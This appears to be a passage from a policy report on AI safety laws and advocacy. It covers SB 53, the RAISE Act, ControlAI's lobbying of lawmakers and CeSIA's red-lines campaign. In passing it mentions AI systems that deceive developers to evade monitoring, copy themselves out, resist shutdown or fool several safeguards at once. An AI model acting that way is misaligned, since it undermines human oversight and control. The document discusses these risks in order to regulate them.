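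A final round of bargaining weakened the bill in September. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost the new whistleblower protections, and companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used internally. Several kinds of incident now had to be reported only if someone was hurt. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

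The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not make the change Governor Newsom had asked for most clearly, which was to take account of where a system is used. It keeps the vetoed bill's computing threshold but reserves most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the threshold did, although by 2025 he also had a report from his own experts to rely on.

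### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Bores began with a memo listing four duties for AI companies: have a safety plan, get an outside party to review it, don't fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the outside review and the whistleblower protections were dropped first, before the legislature voted. Bores's office explained that existing labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

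The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) still prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some smaller models distilled from larger ones.

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law. Bores negotiated a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept his 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025 and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributed the changes to pressure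 from the technology industry.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also has features that California's law lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise large developers, which must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay the office's costs.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (final text, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
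| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations and costing over $100 million, and of large modifications of them | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Safety plans | Detailed plan, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | Large developers publish a plan and must follow it | As in SB 53 |
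| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Audits | Independent, every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages and court orders | No damages for harm | No damages for harm; no private lawsuits under the act |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who handle critical safety risks | No section of its own |
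| Penalties | Where a violation did harm or posed an imminent threat, up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### What the compromises cost

The most important loss was the rule against releasing dangerous models. Under either law, a company can find that its new model poses a serious risk of catastrophe, publish a summary of that finding and release the model anyway, as long as its own safety plan allows it. The attorney general can act if the company lies about the risk or breaks its plan, but not because the plan is too weak.

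SB 53 also has much smaller penalties. If the computing power for a model cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that did harm. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A fine that size would affect a company mainly through the publicity.

A less visible loss is that the enacted laws require companies to report fewer warning shots. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The enacted laws require a report only if the event kills or injures someone. They treat loss of control the same way, except that a company must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way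 that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that copied itself to an outside server without deceiving anyone or causing injury would therefore probably not be reportable, although regulators would have good reason to want to know about it.

The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that dangerous conduct inside an AI company may break no law, and the panel recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, which excludes thousands of staff, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. California's general labour law protects other employees who report violations of the act, but not necessarily those who report dangerous but legal conduct.

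The surviving provisions do address catastrophic risk. Both laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful oversight or evading human control. Large developers must explain how they manage these risks, including in models they have not released. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. A ban on release would not have addressed the risks from internal use, which Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has argued include many of the most worrying ones.

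It is unclear how much SB 53 and the RAISE Act reduce the risk. The Secure AI Project's letter described SB 53's requirements as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That helped to sell the bill, but it also meant a careful company had little to change. The law's main effect on such a company is to make it harder to back out of its safety commitments, because it must now follow its published plan and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. Officials and outsiders also get information that companies could previously withhold. That may help them act later, but neither law gives the state power to stop a dangerous model.

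### Lobbying and the campaign against Alex Bores

OpenAI's lobbyists urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, according to a Politico report that Encode republished on its website. Calvin said the company had also worked to weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin's home. The resulting publicity brought Encode more attention than it had ever had.

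Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, confirmed much of Calvin's account of the lobbying. In May 2026 he told Politico that the company had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors, who worried that strict rules would cost their states business. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. Lehane had reason to exaggerate his influence, but the changes made after each governor became involved are consistent with his account.

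The industry also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates), started in the summer of 2025 and raised more than $75 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. In November it promised to keep Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, out of the House as punishment for the RAISE Act. Other super PACs, backed by Meta and Google, spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

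Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, enough to cover the Center for AI Policy's proposed restart budget for more than four years. Competing super PACs spent over $18 million supporting him, about $12 million of it from Public First Action, a network with ties to Anthropic. In June 2026, Bores finished a close second among five candidates in the Democratic primary.

Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the result a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, because it had shown that supporters of AI safety could raise money too. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." The industry had not gained an ally in the winner, Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres.

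Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the advertisements, so it is hard to tell from the result whether they worked. The campaign does not seem to have been very effective as a warning to other legislators. That summer Illinois enacted a law, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic, that copies much of the California and New York rules and adds compulsory outside audits. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. But Bores's defeat might still deter legislators who have no prospect of $18 million in support.

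### The laws in late 2026 and attempts to override them

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so there is still little evidence of how companies behave under these rules.

Opponents have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 a proposed national moratorium failed after state lawmakers united against it to defend their powers (Project Liberty, *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*). President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so the dispute returned to Congress. In 2026 Encode and other groups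 collected more than 3,800 signatures urging Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts not to co-sponsor a bill that would override state rules.

By early December, Congress had not overridden state AI laws, and the three main federal proposals on frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The California and New York laws each let a company meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved.

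### Did early rules fix a mistaken approach in place?

Dean Ball's fear of locking in the wrong approach is plausible. Legislators who act early have to define the danger before anyone understands it well. Companies then organise their compliance around that definition, other states copy it, and few politicians want to reopen a settled law. Ball advised the Trump White House on AI and by June 2026 was about to join OpenAI, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his objection still deserves an answer.

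The part about copying has proved correct. SB 53 and then the final RAISE Act adopted SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, despite Newsom's warning about smaller models. New York dropped its coverage of distilled models to match California, which makes that warning more relevant. Lehane calls his strategy "reverse federalism," in which OpenAI encourages large states to pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard.

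The compromises also made the rules harder to correct, which should have concerned people who worried about outdated definitions. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year by regulation, with the approval of a new expert board. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the law's scope. In the enacted version, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

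Encode replies on its website that doing nothing also risks bad law. If a disaster happened before any rules were in place, the public might demand much harsher ones, as it did after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Encode argues that transparency and incident reporting improve safety without restricting companies much. They should also produce evidence for better rules later, which a fixed technical standard would not do.

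So far, later states have changed the rules they copied. New York chose a faster reporting deadline than California and gave its new office the power to write further rules. Illinois added audits, which both earlier laws had omitted. On this evidence, Ball is right that the first law to pass becomes a template, but later versions have been stricter, and the template's mistakes are mostly omissions. Two years is a short test, though, and a federal law that adopted the same definitions and overrode state laws would be much harder to correct.

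### Did the fight make AI safety partisan?

The state campaigns give some support to funders' reported fear of partisanship. Democratic governors signed all three state laws, the California Democratic Party endorsed SB 53, and a Republican president tried to curb such laws. A voter who knew only these facts could reasonably think AI safety is a Democratic cause.

The votes and alliances were more mixed. Leading Democrats helped to defeat SB 1047, while Musk supported it. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, but that vote is weak evidence of support for the final text because Assembly amendments later added its main transparency rules. BillTrack50 lists a Republican, Tony Palumbo, among the RAISE Act's co-sponsors. The Trump administration has since taken more interest in regulating frontier models.

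Some of the divisions are also hard to blame on these bills. Vance dismissed AI safety at the Paris summit in February 2025, before New York's senators had introduced the RAISE Act and months before California enacted SB 53. The most expensive fight was in a Democratic primary between candidates who had both supported the law at issue.

A more immediate danger is that AI safety will look like a quarrel between companies. Much of the money spent defending Bores came from a network tied to Anthropic, and much of the money spent against him came from a group that OpenAI's president helped fund. Opponents can now present almost any safety proposal as one company's attempt to hurt another. Small groups such as Encode were less open to this charge because they sold no AI models, but they had less money.

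## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers in Britain and Canada

In Britain, the nonprofit ControlAI gave lawmakers of every party the same message, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and governments should stop anyone from building it. Andrea Miotti founded and runs the group. Its staff began meeting British parliamentarians in September 2024, and by May 2026 they had persuaded 125 of them to sign a public statement. American campaigns for AI laws, by contrast, were drawn into party politics and quarrels between companies.

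ControlAI asked each lawmaker for a signature, which makes its campaign easier to measure than the Center for AI Policy's. The Center held far more meetings in Washington, but outsiders could see little of their results.

### The method

ControlAI expects politicians to act once they understand the danger and know that their colleagues do too. Preventing superintelligence would take money, diplomatic effort and years of attention, and ControlAI (2026) argues that no country will commit these unless it is convinced of the risk. This is nearly the opposite of Whittlestone's advice to take a government's level of interest as given.

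An evaluation by lgonza and a colleague on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes the work with Parliament as a funnel with five steps: cold outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action. Staff write to every lawmaker without an introduction and brief anyone who agrees to meet. They ask for a signature, then encourage those who sign to speak or write about the risk. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, published one such article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), on the website LabourList. The last step is to get supporters to use parliamentary tools such as debates, amendments and bills.

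Signatories of the British statement note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They distinguish specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, from superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". They call on the UK to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

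Signing the statement is a limited commitment for a politician. Its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, and it doesn't mention a ban. Labour had already promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was holding the party to its own policy. Even so, several MPs and staffers who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The policy adviser who gave most of the briefings recalls in ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes feared they were right. ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed.

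The adviser now asks how many people are behind a piece of advice, and wants far more evidence before giving up a central message than before changing a minor one. The signatures show that the prediction was wrong, but they don't show that the word helped. A milder statement might have attracted more signatures, though ControlAI would have learned less from them about what the signatories were willing to say.

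One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then she has brought up possible actions earlier in the conversation. A backbencher (an MP who is not a minister or an opposition spokesperson) can't negotiate a treaty but can question a minister or sponsor an amendment. Green-Lowe similarly advised bringing Congress finished proposals.

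She also gives advice on how to behave in meetings. She once turned down an MP's offer of coffee because the queue was long and the meeting was already late. A colleague accepted, and later explained that people who rush through their talking points look as if they want to make a sale and leave. She recommends deciding in advance which parts of a proposal are essential, so that the rest can be traded away.

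In her briefings, a lawmaker's party mattered less than whether they had studied computer science, had worked on problems that need international cooperation, or had a child in the technology industry. She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to need different approaches. Many lawmakers were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. She advises giving every party the same arguments, because politicians will notice if the message changes with the audience.

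In a discussion on LessWrong, one critic called ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Another participant denied that the campaign had misled anyone. This criticism applies less to the briefings on superintelligence, because ControlAI states its aim in the first meeting.

### What a signature costs

The adviser had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, as she reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The number of British supporters passed 100 in December 2025 and 110 by the end of January 2026. By March, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it worked, and more than 90 US congressional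 offices.

By 5 May 2026 the British campaign had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories. Among lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5 percent went on to sign. The ratio of signatories to meetings, 78 percent, overstates the success rate because some people signed without a meeting.

At that rate, 160 meetings with new people would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so supporters would have signed by email or before their meeting began. This estimate is rough, since some meetings were follow-ups and others may have included several lawmakers, but it suggests more than a third of the signatures did not depend on a briefing. That fits ControlAI's expectation that support would spread from one politician to another, although some of these supporters may already have been worried about AI.

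About three full-time staff worked on British lawmakers. Over the 16 months that the evaluators count, they did four years of work in total and gained 31 signatures per person per year, or one for about every seven working days. The actual cost is unknown because ControlAI says only that its budget is small compared to the scale of the problem. If each adviser cost £80,000 a year, including overheads, a signature would have cost about £2,600. Counting all nine to 15 of ControlAI's employees, many of whom worked on publicity or other countries, would make that three to five times as high.

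The 16 months start in December 2024, but the adviser says the briefings began that September. Counting from September adds about four months and lowers the rate to 25 signatures per person per year, or nine working days per signature. That is still little work for a politician's public support.

### Emails from constituents

ControlAI also has an online tool that helps people write to their representatives. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. The evaluators credit these emails with roughly five to ten of the 125 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the emails went out after mid-2025, so they can't explain much of the campaign's early growth.

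Emails to MPs rarely gained a supporter, but they were quick to write. If each took three minutes, constituents needed between 50 and 100 hours to gain each supporter, while ControlAI's advisers needed roughly 55 to 70 hours per signature. By this estimate, an hour of a constituent's time gained nearly as many supporters as an hour of an adviser's, although this leaves out the staff time needed to build the tool and the mailing list. The advisers also built relationships that later led to amendments and a bill.

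The count of five to ten includes only signatures that resulted directly from the emails. Some emails may also have made an MP more willing to accept a meeting, while others probably got only an automatic reply.

Letters can achieve much more as part of a large campaign. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth started the Big Ask, a campaign for a binding law on climate change. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. More than 100 organisations also backed the campaign, and the public already accepted that climate change was a problem. ControlAI's emails had neither advantage, so their poor results are weak evidence of what a mass campaign on AI could achieve.

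### Comparison with other campaigns

The evaluation compares ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns, including the Big Ask. The evaluators conclude that it was among the fastest and most efficient, and they recommend giving ControlAI more money. They disclose that they belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They got most of their data on the campaign from ControlAI.

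The table shows four of the campaigns. The rates per staff member are the evaluators' yearly totals divided by their estimates of how many people worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Who signed | Period | Signatures per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 members of UK and devolved legislatures | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17 to 29 |
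| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6 to 12 |

ControlAI's speed looks less exceptional when only MPs are counted. Of its 125 supporters, 32 sat in devolved legislatures, which have no power over national security. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so ControlAI had recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, whereas the People's Pledge recruited 87 in a year. ControlAI's advantage in efficiency is also uncertain, because Zero Hour's range includes ControlAI's rate. But Zero Hour relied heavily on volunteers, and the evaluators are right that climate change was a far more familiar subject.

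They consider ControlAI's request demanding compared with signing a motion or joining a caucus, which requires almost nothing of an MP. They also point out that ControlAI started without the friendly insiders, celebrities or established organisation that helped other campaigns. These are good reasons to be impressed by the support of 46 MPs. But all eight other campaigns were well known and fairly successful, so the comparison can't show how often new campaigns fail.

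A harder problem is the lack of a control group. Only about one in ten British lawmakers met ControlAI, and those who accepted an invitation to discuss human extinction were probably more receptive than those who ignored it. Some might have taken up the issue anyway as AI got more news coverage. Isolating the effect of a briefing would require choosing at random which lawmakers to approach, as researchers have done in studies of lobbying on other subjects.

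The evaluators answer that ControlAI must have been the main reason, because politicians had spoken out in such numbers only in the UK. ControlAI's work plausibly explains the signatures, but it less convincingly explains why British politicians were willing to listen, since the UK had held the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up its own institute to test AI models. Results from a second country are a better test of ControlAI's influence.

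### One staff member in Canada

ControlAI's Canadian campaign depends mainly on Samuel Buteau, who previously worked on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Buteau held his first meeting in July 2025. ControlAI says he briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. By late November he had given more than 200 briefings to over 135 MPs and senators, each of whom heard him for at least half an hour. He reports these figures in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), a retrospective he posted under the name Ishual.

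Outsiders can partly check his account, because Canadian lobbyists must register their arranged conversations with politicians. His page on the tracking website Lobbied, *Samuel Buteau*, showed 114 communications in the year to July 2026, some with two or three lawmakers at once. That is consistent with the number of briefings he reports.

ControlAI asked Canadian politicians for more than it had first asked of British ones. Signatories of its *Campaign Statement* for Canada agree that the country should negotiate a verified international ban on superintelligent AI. The statement had 33 supporters when it became public in June 2026 and more than 40 by November. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, so the number of names probably understates the support.

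These results partly address the concern that the lawmakers who accept briefings are already receptive. Buteau has briefed nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, whereas ControlAI has briefed perhaps a tenth of the British one, so he can't have met only enthusiasts. If he briefed all 40 supporters before they signed, about 30 percent of the lawmakers he briefed have signed. That is lower than the British rate, as expected given his broader audience and bolder request. He gained about 28 supporters per year of work, close to the British figure of 25 to 31.

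Buteau and the adviser in London got similar results per year of work, even though Buteau had ten years of experience in AI research and the adviser was not known as a scientist. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on one person's talent or credentials, although two people are a small sample and both had the same organisation's support.

ControlAI says its work led to hearings on AI risk in Canada's Parliament. Its representatives have appeared before two committees in each house. Connor Leahy, its US director, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that superintelligence could cause human extinction. He also testified to the House of Commons ethics committee with Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI, and urged Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. The committees also heard from other organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

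Others also influenced these politicians. A Canadian group had been working on catastrophic risk in Ottawa before ControlAI arrived, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected scientists in AI, were speaking to governments and the press. The Canadian government has not adopted a ban. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". The AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded that the government was following the situation and that solutions exist, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026).

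### From signatures to a bill

In Britain, ControlAI's supporters began to use Parliament's procedures in early 2026. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence that January. In the 8 January debate, one peer asked the government to acknowledge that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such debates don't change the law, but a minister has to respond on the record.

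Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to call for limits on superintelligence in the Commons on 26 October, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). The following month, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) presented a debate of Lake's as the first of its kind. Whether it was the first depends on how narrowly one defines the subject, since MPs had discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber, in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

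Sobel drafted an amendment to the government's cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's help and proposed it on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

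The amendment was a modest request with a realistic route into law, since government bills usually pass and an amendment that ministers accept is likely to take effect. The proposal also followed Whittlestone's other advice, to find measures that serve a goal the government already has. A shutdown power would be useful in a serious cyberattack even if superintelligence never arrived.

Sobel then went much further, introducing a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in the UK. The bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also establish powers to monitor and control such work. ControlAI drafted it and published it the day before Sobel introduced it, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported.

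ControlAI found a sponsor for its text, which the Center for AI Policy never managed in Washington, but this was easier in Britain. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. MPs often use it to draw attention to an issue. Such bills seldom become law, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* makes the same point about private members' bills in general.

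Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

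This letter is better evidence of political support than the original statement, because its signatories endorsed a specific ban that the government opposed. It also had nearly as many signatories as the milder statement, which 93 people at Westminster had signed by May. If most of the letter's signatories had also signed the statement, ControlAI had persuaded a large majority of its supporters there to take a much bolder position. The timing may have helped, since the letter came just after the former Anthropic researcher's warning.

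The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was still considering other measures, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of the Guardian's report. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November.

### Effects on government policy

The signatures have not led to a law, and ministers have adopted neither the ban nor the binding regulation that the original statement called for. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister's opening answer was about a bill to promote economic growth and the research of the AI Security Institute (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government still could not agree on how far AI rules should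 go or which risks they should address.

By the end of November, Prime Minister Burnham was talking about the problem in terms close to ControlAI's. He told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction, according to *Burnham* (Self, 2026). He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and his office publicised this principle the same day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

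ControlAI may have contributed to this change. It had briefed the prime minister's office by May, and the September letter had asked Burnham to seek an international agreement. But he spoke after months of alarming news about AI, and he might have said the same thing even if nobody had signed the letter. His principle is also weaker than a ban, because a company could accept that humans must stay in control, insist that its own safeguards ensure this, and keep trying to build superintelligence.

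The campaign's choice of audience may also limit its influence. ControlAI has mainly briefed backbench MPs and peers, while the AI industry concentrates on ministers, who decide what the government will propose. The evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Meetings don't prove influence, but a minister who hears mostly from companies will know their objections to a bill better than the arguments for it. Backbenchers can put pressure on ministers, and some later become ministers themselves, but either could take more time than ControlAI believes is left.

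Even a British ban would have a limited direct effect, because most leading AI companies are based in the United States or China. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception. ControlAI sees national bans as a step towards a coalition of countries that would treat superintelligence like nuclear weapons, with inspections and sanctions for those who break the rules. Nobody has shown that middle powers such as Britain and Canada could persuade the United States and China to join. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will give Burnham an opportunity to try to persuade them.

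## CeSIA's work with officials and international bodies

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) spends most of its time working with the officials and ministers' advisers who decide what a government will propose, the group ControlAI has met least often. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie co-founded CeSIA after working on technical safety. The think tank's website shows little of what its staff do. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), Segerie says that 70 percent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker.

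### Advice for a handful of officials

The French constitution explains much of this choice. Voters elect the president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who usually isn't a member of parliament. Their offices and a few ministries decide what France proposes at the G7 and what its AI safety institute does, while the main AI law comes from the European Union. Segerie thinks two or three people in the French executive matter most, and that briefing them is a better use of time than trying to persuade a whole parliament. He leans against copying ControlAI's campaign in France, though if he had three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to a similar campaign. Briefing a few key people also suits work with international bodies, because there is no world parliament to lobby.

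An advocate should also behave differently with a small audience. Segerie used to arrive with prepared talking points and insist on delivering them, a style he calls "the bazooka". He finds this acceptable with hundreds of MPs, since one bad meeting does little harm, but it can ruin a relationship when there are only three or four officials and they all know each other. He now starts as a "useful assistant", finding out what an official is working on that month, sending a short note about it and making introductions. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to CeSIA's real concern, and by then will trust the answer.

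Many of the memos reassure officials that a measure is politically safe, for example because another official document already uses the same wording. CeSIA's poll with the firm OpinionWay serves the same purpose. It found that French supporters of limits on AI outnumber opponents nine to one, across party lines.

Outsiders can check a few of the results, or will soon be able to. The G7's Hiroshima Process asks AI companies to answer a questionnaire and publishes their replies. CeSIA says it helped add questions about whistleblower protection and about the point at which a model's risks become unreasonable. At UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, a working group was drafting a report that covered dangerous uses of AI but hardly mentioned dangerous behaviour by AI systems. CeSIA drafted a section on the latter, and the group included it. These are small changes to non-binding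 documents, but the public can see when a company skips a question in the G7 questionnaire.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The invisible side of AI governance*, a colleague in France doubted that CeSIA had caused the larger successes mentioned in the post. Segerie agreed that his list could look like a claim of credit and added that CeSIA had been absent from most of those negotiations. The colleague's other criticism is harder to answer: with so few officials involved, one clumsy group could spoil access for everyone else, and outsiders can't correct a bad private memo because they never see it. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's bill received detailed public criticism within weeks.

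Segerie measures success mainly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that officials have influenced CeSIA more than it has influenced them. Segerie takes this objection seriously, and also admits that an election can end access to a minister's office.

The two groups disagree partly about whether small improvements add up. If three safeguards each miss a dangerous AI system one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But a system that can deceive one safeguard may deceive the others in the same way, and the chance that all three miss it then rises towards one in ten. Segerie accepts that this may happen with technical safeguards. He expects audits, limits on release and liability laws to fail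 for different reasons, so he thinks they are worth adding one at a time.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA's best-known project, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), was a public appeal that depended on private coordination. It asks governments to agree on things AI systems must never do and people must never do with them. CeSIA initiated it with The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Segerie and The Future Society's Niki Iliadis were the lead organisers. Some of Segerie's team had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris summit in February 2025, but it took seven months.

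The organisers launched the call on 22 September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week, with more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. Segerie noted that Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council about it that week. The call now has more than 300 individual signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, and Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI bills, all signed. Several prominent Chinese scientists and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed, which makes it harder to dismiss the call as a Western project. Few signatories hold executive power, and Segerie says that people who do generally can't sign such statements.

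The text is a few paragraphs long. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that meaningful human control will become harder to maintain, and it lists dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

The call doesn't say what the red lines should be. An accompanying Q&A offers examples, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on systems that copy or improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that nobody can shut down. The organisers endorse none of them and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that the letter suggested routes to a treaty but demanded no concrete next steps. Leaving the red lines open made the call easy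 to sign, since someone worried about autonomous weapons and someone worried about superintelligence could each imagine the red lines they wanted, but it also gave governments nothing specific to accept or refuse.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters on a website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, shows how much work remains. Anyone drafting a ban on "power-seeking" by AI would have to decide whether a system breaks it by acquiring extra computing power for a harmless task. Unauthorised self-copying is easier to define. But the supporters also want developers to prove in advance that their systems won't cross a line, and they concede that for many current language models "probably they cannot". Strict enforcement could therefore keep many existing products off the market, which helps explain why governments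 might welcome the principle but avoid the details.

Even the clearer examples could be evaded. A reader commenting on *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, the launch announcement on LessWrong, asked what a ban on self-improvement would achieve if a company had an employee approve whatever its AI proposed.

### What governments have done since

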